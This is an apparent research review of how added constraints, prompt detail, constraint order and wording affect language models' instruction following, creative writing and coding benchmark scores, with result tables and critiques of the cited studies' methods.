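In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must also follow a single format rule, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. The models answered benchmark questions with and without a rule from IFEval, and programs checked both the answer and the format. The table shows how many answers were correct with and without a rule.

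| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| Arithmetic word problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

Models recalled facts about as well with a format rule as without one, but did worse on the other tasks. A format rule doesn't change which number solves an arithmetic problem, so the loss on arithmetic can't come from having fewer correct numbers. It may come partly from the scoring program, which takes the last number in a response as the answer. If a rule requires extra text at the end, a correct solution could be marked wrong.

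Mittal's most striking figure, a drop from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, is misleading because it compares one arithmetic problem without a rule to a chain of three problems with a rule. There is no result for three problems without a rule, so the extra problems may account for much of the drop. But o4-mini scored 53.7% on five problems with a rule, so the low score on three is hard to attribute to the number of problems alone.

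Extra tasks can also reduce compliance with format rules. When Mittal added five arithmetic problems to the original IFEval prompts, the share of responses that followed the format rule fell from 86% to 67% for o4-mini and by similar amounts for the other two models. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a response and least for bans on commas or certain words.

Mittal interprets this as a form of forgetting, but ambiguous prompts may contribute. Suppose a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem. A model might put the phrase at the end of the essay and solve the problem afterwards, and the response would fail the check.

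Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end. A reminder adds no constraint, so it doesn't change which responses are valid. But the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, so the model had to apply the rule only to the benchmark answer. That may have been easier, and may explain some of the large gain.

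### The same constraints in a different order

Reordering independent constraints gives a cleaner comparison, because a response that meets them in one order meets them in any other. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints each and presented every combination in 12 orders. They ranked the constraints by how often a model failed to meet them, then scored each order as

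order index = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) / all pairs

The index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Most of the models did better when the hard constraints came first. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 53.3% | 61.0% |
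| Joint success rate | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Writing in a given language | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Avoiding commas | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Required start or end | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% |

The difference was larger when a user gave the constraints one at a time and the model revised its response after each one. In its final response, Llama 3 8B met 44.5% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 70.7% when the hardest came first.

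The order of the constraints doesn't change the number of valid responses, so that number can't explain these differences. But order explains only a small part of the difficulty. Even with the best order, Llama 3 8B met all seven constraints in 3.5% of single responses. The rest of the difficulty could come from a small set of valid responses, from interference, or from constraints that are hard on their own.

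### The same request in different words

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint, and three change an existing constraint or the task. Only the rewordings leave the set of valid responses unchanged. The added constraints shrink it but, as in SustainScore, are not graded.

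The table shows how often two models succeeded on every prompt in a group.

| Prompts in the group | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Original and three with an added constraint | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Original and three with a changed constraint or task | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% |

Some of this fall occurs because the model has to succeed on every prompt in a group. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of success on each prompt and its failures were independent, it would succeed on all four prompts in a group 84.6% of the time. Its actual results for groups of four are all higher than that, so the rewordings may be no harder than the originals on average. The table does show that success on a particular task can depend on the wording, even when exactly the same responses are valid.

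Comparing added constraints with rewordings is more informative. Of the prompts that GPT-5 originally got right, it still got about 97% right after either one rewording or one added constraint. It succeeded on all three rewordings for 94% of the prompts, and on all three versions with an added constraint for 90%. For Llama 3.3 70B, these last two figures were 97% and 87%. Compatible constraints therefore seem to lower performance more than rewording does, though for GPT-5 the extra loss from a single constraint is very small.

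Dong and colleagues also varied the length limits in 48 prompts. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could cause many failures for Qwen3-8B. Every response that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model failed on prompts that were less specific than ones it had passed.

### Attention to the constraints

Language models contain components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Qi and colleagues studied these heads to look for a mechanism that could explain the lost solutions. For each head and each step of a response, they found the smallest group of tokens that received half of the attention. They then calculated a score by dividing the constraints' share of this group by the constraints' share of the whole context. If constraints make up 20% of the context and 40% of the group, the score is 2.

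On mathematics problems, failed responses had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with solving the problem.

Zeng and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They estimated how much each word of the prompt influenced the responses of Llama 3 8B. Constraints had the most influence overall when the hardest came first, and the model also met the most constraints in that order. The exceptions were constraints on content and on the start or end of the response, which didn't gain influence in this order and which the model met less often.

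The two findings are compatible, because Zeng and colleagues measured whether responses met the constraints, while Qi and colleagues measured whether responses solved the problem. Attention to the constraints could help a model meet them but make it worse at solving the problem. Both results are correlations, however, and the causation could run the other way. A model may attend more to the constraints because it has already made a mistake or has trouble meeting a constraint. To test this, researchers would need to change the attention directly and see whether the model then solves more problems.

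## Creative tasks and the supply of similar training examples

The training data may also explain part of the decline. A model trained on many stories can answer a loose request by reworking one of them. A specific request matches fewer stories, and perhaps none, so the model has to compose more of the text itself.

### Fewer familiar stories

*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024), a test of creative writing, illustrates this hypothesis with a request for a story about a dragon. A model could reproduce the best dragon story in its training data, which might be better than anything an average person would write. Fewer training stories combine a dragon, love and the sea, so a request for all three gives the model less to draw on.

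Stories that match a prompt can run out quickly as constraints are added. If each constraint ruled out half of the remaining stories, a collection of a million would contain about 7,800 matches after seven constraints and almost certainly none after 39. A model could still adapt a story that meets most of the constraints, but it would have to change more of the story as the number of constraints grew.

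The hypothesis differs from the shrinking-set argument because S(x) contains every possible valid response, whether or not anyone has written it. A request for the opening line of a famous speech has one valid response, but the training data may contain thousands of copies. Countless responses would satisfy a request for a ferry captain's love letter to a lighthouse, yet the training data may have no close match. The supply of similar examples can't be the only factor, however, since models can repeat a newly invented sentence that no training text contains.

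### How CS4 works

Atmakuru and colleagues used GPT-4 to write constraints in two ways. For 50 ideas for realistic fiction, it invented 39 constraints per idea, such as setting the story in a small coastal town. The researchers avoided fantasy, where constraints are easy to meet because almost anything can happen. For 50 other prompts, GPT-4 derived constraints from a human-written story, such as starting with a bored astronaut in a spaceship, so at least one story was known to fit.

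Each of the 100 lists of 39 constraints produced five prompts, which used the first 7, 15, 23, 31 or all 39 constraints, for a total of 500 prompts.

GPT-4 first wrote a base story of under 500 words without seeing the constraints, and each model then revised it to meet them in about 500 words. This made the stories easier to compare and kept models from reciting the human-written story the constraints were based on.

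Atmakuru and colleagues tested six models with about seven billion parameters each. Three were versions of OLMo, a model with public training data. OLMo Base was trained only to predict text. OLMo SFT was also trained on example responses. OLMo Instruct went through both of these stages and then preference training, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people prefer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged which constraints each story met and rated its coherence out of 5. The researchers combined the two results into a score called Quality Under n Constraints:

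QUCₙ = (coherence / 5) × share of constraints met

Suppose a model's stories average 4 out of 5 for coherence and meet 80% of seven constraints. QUC₇ is then 4/5 × 0.8, or 0.64. If coherence drops to 3.5 and the model meets 60% of 39 constraints, QUC₃₉ is 3.5/5 × 0.6, or 0.42. The difference, 0.22, is the Relative Creativity Score (RCS). Despite the name, a lower RCS is better, because it means quality fell less.

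The score includes both coherence and constraints because a model can sacrifice one for the other. Atmakuru and colleagues give the example of a story that must include a surprising event at a school and a hero who enjoys reading at home. "John enjoys reading at home. Then, something surprising happened at school!" meets both constraints but is barely coherent as a story.

### Results for six small models

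The table shows results for the constraints derived from human stories. QUC₇ is the sum of the reported QUC₃₉ and RCS, and the fifth column is QUC₃₉ divided by QUC₇.

| Model | QUC₇ | QUC₃₉ | RCS | Share of quality kept | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 76% | 488 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 67% | 657 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 56% | 513 |
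| OLMo Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 52% | 531 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 60% | 572 |
| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 52% | 843 |

Every model did worse with more constraints, but coherence and compliance did not always fall together. Between 7 and 23 constraints, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer constraints. Ratings for grammar and likeability changed little for any model.

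RCS can make a weak model look creative. OLMo Base has the second-lowest RCS in the table, but only because its stories were already poor with seven constraints. As more constraints were added, it kept the same share of its quality as OLMo Instruct, which has the highest RCS.

The comparison between OLMo SFT and OLMo Instruct is the main evidence for the training-example hypothesis. OLMo Instruct led by 0.16 with seven constraints but by only 0.04 with 39. For the constraints that GPT-4 invented, the lead shrank from 0.08 to almost nothing. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training helps a model choose the best of several suitable stories from its training data, which would give it no advantage when only one story fits.

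### Other explanations for the decline

CS4 does not show that the models were reworking training stories, because Atmakuru and colleagues did not measure how similar the responses were to the training data. They acknowledge that such a comparison may be necessary despite its cost.

Interference or a lack of space could explain the decline. A 500-word story has about 71 words for each of seven constraints, but only about 13 for each of 39. Compounding can't explain it, because QUC uses the average share of constraints met and doesn't require a story to meet all of them.

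The length of a story can affect how many constraints a model meets. In *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a later test that also uses 39 constraints per prompt, GPT-5 Mini met 95% of constraints derived from a single human story when asked for about 500 words, but 64% when asked for 125. A strong model can therefore fit nearly all 39 constraints into about 500 words, though smaller models may need more. In CS4, OLMo Instruct wrote by far the longest stories and still had the largest fall in quality, so lack of space is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

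The base story is another problem because it gave every model a text to rework, whatever its training data contained. A few constraints might require only small changes to that story, while 39 could require rewriting most of it, so the decline may partly measure how hard it is to revise a text. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B met 51% of constraints derived from a news article when it wrote from scratch, but 30% when it edited an existing article. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell by only three percentage points.

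### Measuring overlap with the training data

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared responses directly with the training data of OLMo and Pythia, another family of models with public data. They counted a response as more original when fewer of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) appeared in the training data. The models completed short stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects, and GPT-4o rated the quality of their responses.

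The table shows how OLMo-7B changed from its base version to its Instruct version. Quality is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Quality | Five-word runs absent from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a story | 0.77 → 0.85 | 37% → 42% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.39 → 0.62 | 41% → 71% |
| Solving a practical problem | 0.46 → 0.62 | 52% → 56% |

The Instruct version wrote better responses and reused less wording from its training data. This doesn't fit well with the idea that preference training mainly helps models pick better stories from that data. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and, unlike CS4, doesn't separate preference training from the earlier training on example responses. Padmakumar and colleagues also didn't test whether originality changes as constraints are added.

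By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes a study that used a similar measure and found that preference training considerably reduced originality and that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that such results may differ from theirs because they came from comparing texts with a large collection from the web rather than with the model's own training data.

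Counting n-grams also misses stories that a model has retold in new words, the kind of reworking that matters most here. Unusual wording is not a reliable sign of creativity either. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that most expressions with highly unusual n-grams are not creative, and that some creative expressions use common n-grams.

### Combinations that training texts probably lack

Another approach is to estimate whether a matching training text is likely to exist at all. *Skill-Mix* (2023) is a test in which a model writes a short text that covers a given topic and demonstrates k given skills, such as using a metaphor. The expected number of training texts for a particular combination is at most about

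E = (pₛ)ᵏ × pₜ × L

where pₛ is the average share of texts that show a given skill, pₜ is the average share that cover a given topic, and L is the number of sentences in the training data. If E is 0.05, at most about 5% of combinations appear in the training data. A model that succeeds on more than 7.5% of combinations (1.5 × E) must then owe over a third of its successes to combinations it has never seen, even if it succeeds on every familiar one.

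After common skills were excluded, GPT-4 succeeded on about 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six, both above this threshold. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), defines uncommon skills as those that occur in less than 5% of a large text collection. Adding a sixth such skill should therefore make matching training texts at least 20 times rarer, but GPT-4's success rate fell by only about a third.

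The formula treats skills as independent, so it underestimates the supply if certain skills tend to appear together. Even so, a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 did not depend on having the whole combination in its training data.

Familiarity with individual skills may still matter. The follow-up trained two smaller models on texts that combined skills. Both then succeeded on more than 15% of five-skill combinations when the skills and topics came from their training, but on only about 6% when the test also included skills and topics outside their training.

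Training on constraints can help even when the model has no example responses to imitate. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than with up to three, even though the test prompts had at most three. Training on several constraints at once also improved results on IFBench, which uses constraint types absent from the training.

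### Banning the familiar solution

Most constraints in CS4 rule out familiar stories only by chance. In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) target familiar responses directly with a method called denial prompting. A model solves a programming problem, the researchers forbid a technique it used, and the model tries again under a growing list of bans. In one problem, the model must write a program that splits a list of numbers into pairs without using a "while" loop or a hash map, which stores data for quick lookup.

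Such a ban adds many bits of constraint because it rules out responses that the model was likely to give. A model that only reproduces familiar solutions should soon fail, while one that can devise an alternative should keep succeeding.

The problems and the human solutions to them come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Lu, Wang and colleagues score a model on whether it solves each problem and whether its approach differs from the human solutions. GPT-4 did best but still fell short of human creativity on this measure. More elaborate methods, such as searching through several solutions or having the model correct itself, did not significantly improve the scores.

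The number of human solutions that obey a given set of bans is also a rough measure of supply. A low count is ambiguous, however, because people may avoid an approach that is difficult, and a model could struggle with it for the same reason rather than because it has seen few examples.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried denial prompting with OLMo Instruct on their creative tasks. The responses generally became slightly more original and slightly worse. This fits the hypothesis that moving away from familiar text lowers quality, but the effect was small and varied between tasks.

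Results for code may not apply to stories. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks and found that novelty scores were often only weakly correlated with each other. The correlation between finding an unusual programming solution and writing a surprising story was −0.25.

### When a model can copy the constraint

Very specific constraints can be easy to meet because their wording supplies part of the response. Sharma and colleagues used an article about student protests in Alaska. From this article alone, a language model produced the constraint that the text must name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser. A model can meet this constraint by copying the name from the prompt, even though few training texts are likely to mention that organisation.

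CS4 had the same weakness. Atmakuru and colleagues found that many of the constraints that all three versions of OLMo met were specific events or actions that a model could copy into the story. The models had more trouble with interactions between characters or plot lines.

Sharma and colleagues made three changes to discourage copying. They derived constraints from two similar articles, so each constraint had to fit both. In the Alaska example, the resulting constraint is to involve "student government or community groups", and the model chooses the details.

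Some general constraints were too easy, such as a request for detailed accounts of the middle portion of events. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 Mini write an article from the main task without the constraints. If the article met a constraint anyway, they replaced that constraint with a harder one. For news articles, they replaced 53% of the general constraints and 23% of the specific ones.

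They also shortened each response to a quarter of its length and checked again whether it met the constraints. A model would probably lose credit for a required detail that it had mentioned only in passing rather than built the article around.

The table shows the share of constraints met in news articles of about 500 words and in summaries of those articles.

| Constraints | GPT-5 Mini, article | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama-3 8B, article | Llama-3 8B, summary |
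|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| General | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Specific, easy ones replaced | 77.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 9.4% |
| General, easy ones replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 10.6% |

Sharma and colleagues highlight GPT-5 Mini's fall from 90% on specific constraints to 78% on their own general ones. The fall comes from replacing easy constraints, not from making them more general. Making the constraints more general without replacing them raised the score to 95%, as the shrinking-set argument would predict. Replacing the easy specific constraints lowered it to about the same level as on Sharma and colleagues' own general ones.

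The summaries provide better evidence of copying. After the researchers replaced the easy constraints, GPT-5 Mini met specific and general constraints about equally often in full articles, but its summaries met general ones 11 percentage points more often than specific ones. The test itself could account for part of this gap, since summaries tend to drop names and other details, even ones that fit the article well.

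Length also accounts for much of the loss. In a repeat of the test with specific constraints, GPT-5 Mini met 79% of them in full news articles and 29% in summaries. It met only 37% when it wrote a 125-word article directly, so most of the constraints missing from the summaries would probably not have fitted at that length. Llama-3 8B met 21% in short articles but 7% in summaries, which is stronger evidence that it had met many constraints only in passing.

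Sharma and colleagues then tested nine models on news, stories and blog posts, always replacing the easy constraints. The table shows the average share of constraints the models met.

| Type of text | Specific, full text | General, full text | Specific, summary | General, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 64% | 62% | 15% | 18% |
| Stories | 75% | 77% | 28% | 41% |
| Blog posts | 64% | 67% | 33% | 42% |

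Models differed in ways that the averages for full texts don't show. Llama 3.3 70B did better with specific constraints on all three types of text, by nine percentage points on news. LFM2 24B did better with general ones, by 13 points on blog posts. Every prompt had 39 constraints, so all of them would be equally specific if specificity were measured by counting constraints.

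## When more detail makes a prompt easier

Studies of programming and reasoning often find that scores rise as prompts become more specific, the opposite of what Bhuiya and colleagues expect. These studies judge every response by the same standard, however detailed the prompt, whereas in a test such as ManyIFEval, each added constraint is also one more thing to check.

### From a function's name to full instructions

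In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha introduced PartialOrderEval, which presents the same programming problem at many levels of detail. They used 164 Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 120 scientific problems in C++ from ParEval. Half of the ParEval problems require ordinary serial code and half require OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program in parallel.

Each problem has 41 prompts. The shortest gives little more than the function's name and inputs. GPT-4.1 wrote the longest by turning a correct solution into a step-by-step description. The rest are either summaries of that description, with word limits from 10 to 200, or copies of it with sentences or paragraphs removed. The same hidden tests check the model's program for every prompt.

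The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed the tests.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On the serial ParEval problems, the full description raised the model's success rate from 80.0% to 98.3%. The other seven models, from the Qwen and Llama families, showed similar trends, and larger models needed less detail to reach a given score.

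The full descriptions supply a method as well as requirements, because they come from working solutions. Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 25 of the ParEval descriptions because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could not yet solve the problems reliably, so the model's near-perfect scores partly result from the study's design.

To find out which details helped, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of each summary. Input and output formats, unusual cases and step-by-step breakdowns became much more common as the summaries grew longer. The researchers suggest that these details drive the improvement, but they did not remove one kind at a time to test this.

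### "Sort this list", graded two ways

Suppose a prompt contains the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and the request "sort this list". A hidden test accepts only descending order, but the model sorts in ascending order 95% of the time, so it usually fails. Adding "in descending order" tells the model what the test already required, and the model then passes 99% of the time.

Now suppose the grader checks only the stated requirements. Both 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 are sorted, so every response to the short prompt passes. Adding "in descending order" leaves one valid response, and the model fails to give it 1% of the time.

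| Prompt | Hidden test for descending order | Stated requirements only |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort this list" | 5% | 100% |
| "Sort this list in descending order" | 99% | 99% |

The model's responses are the same in both columns. The two graders agree about the detailed prompt and disagree only about the short one.

In general, let T be the set of responses that pass the hidden tests. Because T stays the same when a prompt x becomes a more detailed prompt x′,

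change in success = Σ [q(y|x′) − q(y|x)], summed over all y in T

Fixed grading removes the cost term from the earlier equation for log₂ P(x′), leaving only the shift. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the shift can be negative, as it was in the SustainScore experiments.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that hidden tests settle which reading of an ambiguous prompt is correct before anyone consults a person. Its benchmark has two reference programs for each task, one for each reading, and counts neither as wrong. For "sort this list", one program would sort in ascending order and the other in descending order.

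### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of them, but programs and LLM judges checked the outputs against all 20.

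Models met a requirement about 23 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. Yet in 41% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share of such cases was 71% for format requirements and 23% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather. Stating a requirement therefore helps most when the model would not meet it by default.

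*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) sets long programming tasks from real projects, with written requirements and a description of the interface the code must provide. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower without these additions. The models could then write more varied solutions, but only a narrow range passes the tests, so some working programs could fail.

The additions did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the same benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer, and others are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a news report, describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test required two, so a program that followed the instructions would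 fail.

An older benchmark had similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Careful writing doesn't reliably prevent underspecification either. *TestJack* (2026), a study of flaws in coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. For two tasks, the study generated a further test that the reference solution passed and every audited attempt failed. The attempts failed because the new test accepted only one of two sensible readings of the prompt, not because they were defective. A test that requires descending order when the prompt doesn't specify an order has the same flaw.

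When a test rejects working programs, a more detailed prompt can raise the score without making the programs any better.

### Reasoning problems at three levels of detail

In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim reports large gains from more detailed prompts on 30 reasoning problems, six in each of five categories. GPT-4 wrote a detailed version of each problem and then two vaguer ones, cutting the average length from 124 tokens to 57. GPT-3.5 judged whether each response matched a fixed reference answer.

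With no special prompting technique, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on vague prompts to 83% on detailed ones, and o3-mini's from 34% to 68%. The gains varied by category:

| Category | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decision-making | 52% | 55% | 54% |

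Some of the vague problems may have lost information needed to determine the answer. Kim's rewriting instructions were to keep the core question but remove guidance and constraints. Removing "without replacement" from a probability problem, for example, can change its correct answer, while the grader still uses the old one. But missing information is probably not the whole explanation, because adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's accuracy on vague prompts from 60% to 72% without adding information about the problems.

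With only six problems per category, the differences for decision-making are too small to support Kim's suggestion that too much detail may restrict a model's thinking in open-ended decisions. Nobody checked the problems or reference answers by hand. Kim gives no confidence intervals and advises reading the results as showing only the direction of an effect. The introduction lists o3, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 among the models tested, but the paper contains no results for them.

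### More specialised words

To test how specialised vocabulary affects accuracy, Schreiter replaced a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable nouns or verbs in each question with words of low, intermediate or high specificity. Including the original, this made ten versions of each question for nouns and ten for verbs. Schreiter then correlated specificity with accuracy for four models on three tests.

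Only five of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about one. All five were negative, and four involved verbs. Two of the three strongest negative correlations between verb specialisation and accuracy were on arithmetic word problems, at −0.89 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.87 for Mistral Large 2.

The replacements may have damaged the questions. They included narrower and broader terms as well as synonyms, so "dog" could become "poodle" while the reference answer stayed the same. In a check, the model that identified each word's meaning was right only 79% of the time. Less specific words could also be harmful, and Mistral Large 2 lost the most accuracy when they replaced every noun.

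Schreiter also reports that models perform best when specificity scores are roughly 17.7 to 19.7 for nouns and 8.1 to 10.6 for verbs. These ranges are based on the number of correct answers at each level of specificity, not the proportion. If most questions fall within the ranges, most correct answers will too, even if accuracy is the same at every level.

### Detail that the model doesn't need

When the grading stays the same, added information helps only if the model lacks it and can use it. Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for AI agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on programming tasks with and without such files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Files written by language models lowered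 it by 0.5 points on one benchmark and 2 points on another. None of these changes was statistically significant.

The agents generally followed the instructions, so they explored and tested more, and costs rose by over 20%. But they could already read the code, and one of the two benchmarks had detailed task descriptions that the researchers had designed to be sufficient. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project's documentation does not already contain.

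*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents, though the study could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The agents failed because they implemented features badly, which more information about the project did not fix.

Removing detail is another way to test its value. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered programming prompts by deleting a constraint, making words vaguer or adding formatting errors, and kept the tests unchanged. On HumanEval, about 40 failures became successes for every 100 successes that became failures. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, 99 did for every 100.

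LiveCodeBench prompts contain a description, constraints, examples and format rules, so when something is deleted from one part, the others often still supply it. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) likewise reports that the harm from a defect depends on its type and on the structure of the benchmark's prompts. A ratio near one could also result from random variation, but 69 LiveCodeBench tasks improved consistently across several models.

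In one of these tasks, a program must find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct method subtracts the longest route between two cities from twice the total road length. Given the full prompt, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and answered 14 instead of the correct 11. When the prompt left out the upper limit on road lengths, the model used the correct method. Akli and colleagues think that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, led the model to the wrong formula.

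### When another requirement costs more than it informs

Some additions to a prompt both state a requirement that was already being graded and create a new one. Suppose "sort this list" becomes "sort this list in descending order, separated by semicolons". The test already checked for descending order, and now it also checks for semicolons. If the model succeeded 5% of the time with the original prompt, and now gets the order right 99% of the time and the semicolons right 95% of the time, independently, its success rate rises to 94%. Without the semicolon requirement, it would have risen to 99%.

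Stating one more of the graded requirements in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet the others, even when the graded list stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Other losses had no obvious conflict to explain them, including an 81-point drop in GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples.

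This makes it possible to estimate when another requirement is worth stating. Suppose a prompt already states k requirements and the model meets each at an average rate a(k). Let b be the rate at which it would meet the next requirement unasked. Stating that requirement raises the average over the full list if

a(k+1) − b > k × [a(k) − a(k+1)]

The left side is the gain on the new requirement, and the right side is the total loss on the others. If GPT-4o's rate fell steadily from 98.7% to 85.0%, each added requirement lowered it by about 0.76 points. The 19th requirement would then lower the rates for the other 18 by a combined 13.7 points. Stating it would improve the overall result only if GPT-4o met it less than about 71% of the time when it was left unstated. For Llama, the threshold would be about 61%. These are rough estimates, because real requirements differ in difficulty and stating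 one can also affect those left unstated.

An experiment on shortening prompts gives the best evidence that a prompt can state too much. Yang and colleagues began with prompts that stated 19 requirements and used a search program to choose which to keep. It dropped about half. A second program rewrote the prompts, mostly by grouping and reordering requirements but sometimes by dropping them. The table shows the average share of requirements that Llama 3.3 70B met, including those missing from the prompt.

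| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| About half removed | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Rewritten | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

Removing requirements raised the average by 3.8 points, but most of that gain came from product descriptions. Rewriting raised it by 5.8 points, so the arrangement of a long list may matter as much as its length. The search program chose what to drop by testing combinations, so removing half the requirements at random might well have lowered the scores.

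A longer prompt can work better than a shorter one, as a test with a real prompt for building websites shows. With the original 431-token prompt, a Qwen model met 44.1% of 25 requirements. It met 47.4% with a 121-token version and 53.5% with a rewritten 654-token version.

Leaving out a requirement that a model already meets is also risky, because the model's default behaviour can change. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The estimate above is also for average success. If a response must meet every requirement, it will almost certainly fail when the prompt omits one that the model rarely meets by default.

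Evidence of a turning point is weaker on other tasks. In PartialOrderEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did worse on HumanEval with the full description than with a 200-word summary, but the difference was about ten problems out of 164. On ParEval, the full description gave the best results.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) reports a rise and fall when 20 models filled in missing sentences in stories and articles. The researchers measured each response's similarity to the original text and had GPT-4.1 mini rate its quality.

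| Instructions | Similarity, from 0 to 1 | Quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 3.70 |
| One general instruction | 0.345 | 3.76 |
| A paragraph of sub-tasks | 0.348 | 3.80 |
| A list of sub-tasks | 0.344 | 3.78 |
| The list plus worked examples | 0.295 | 3.64 |

Most of the gain in similarity came from the first instruction. Average quality clearly fell only at the last level, which added worked examples, so the examples may have caused the fall rather than the number of instructions. One small model, DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, accounts for more than a third of that fall, and two models improved.

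Comparing different tasks cannot show where the effect of added detail reverses, because longer descriptions often belong to harder tasks. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to a software framework, the quarter of tasks with the longest descriptions often involved designs with several connected parts. From the second-longest quarter to the longest, Codex 5.5's success rate fell from 66% to 38%, while Claude 4.7's rose from 58% to 74%.

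## Measuring specificity by counting constraints, words or possible answers

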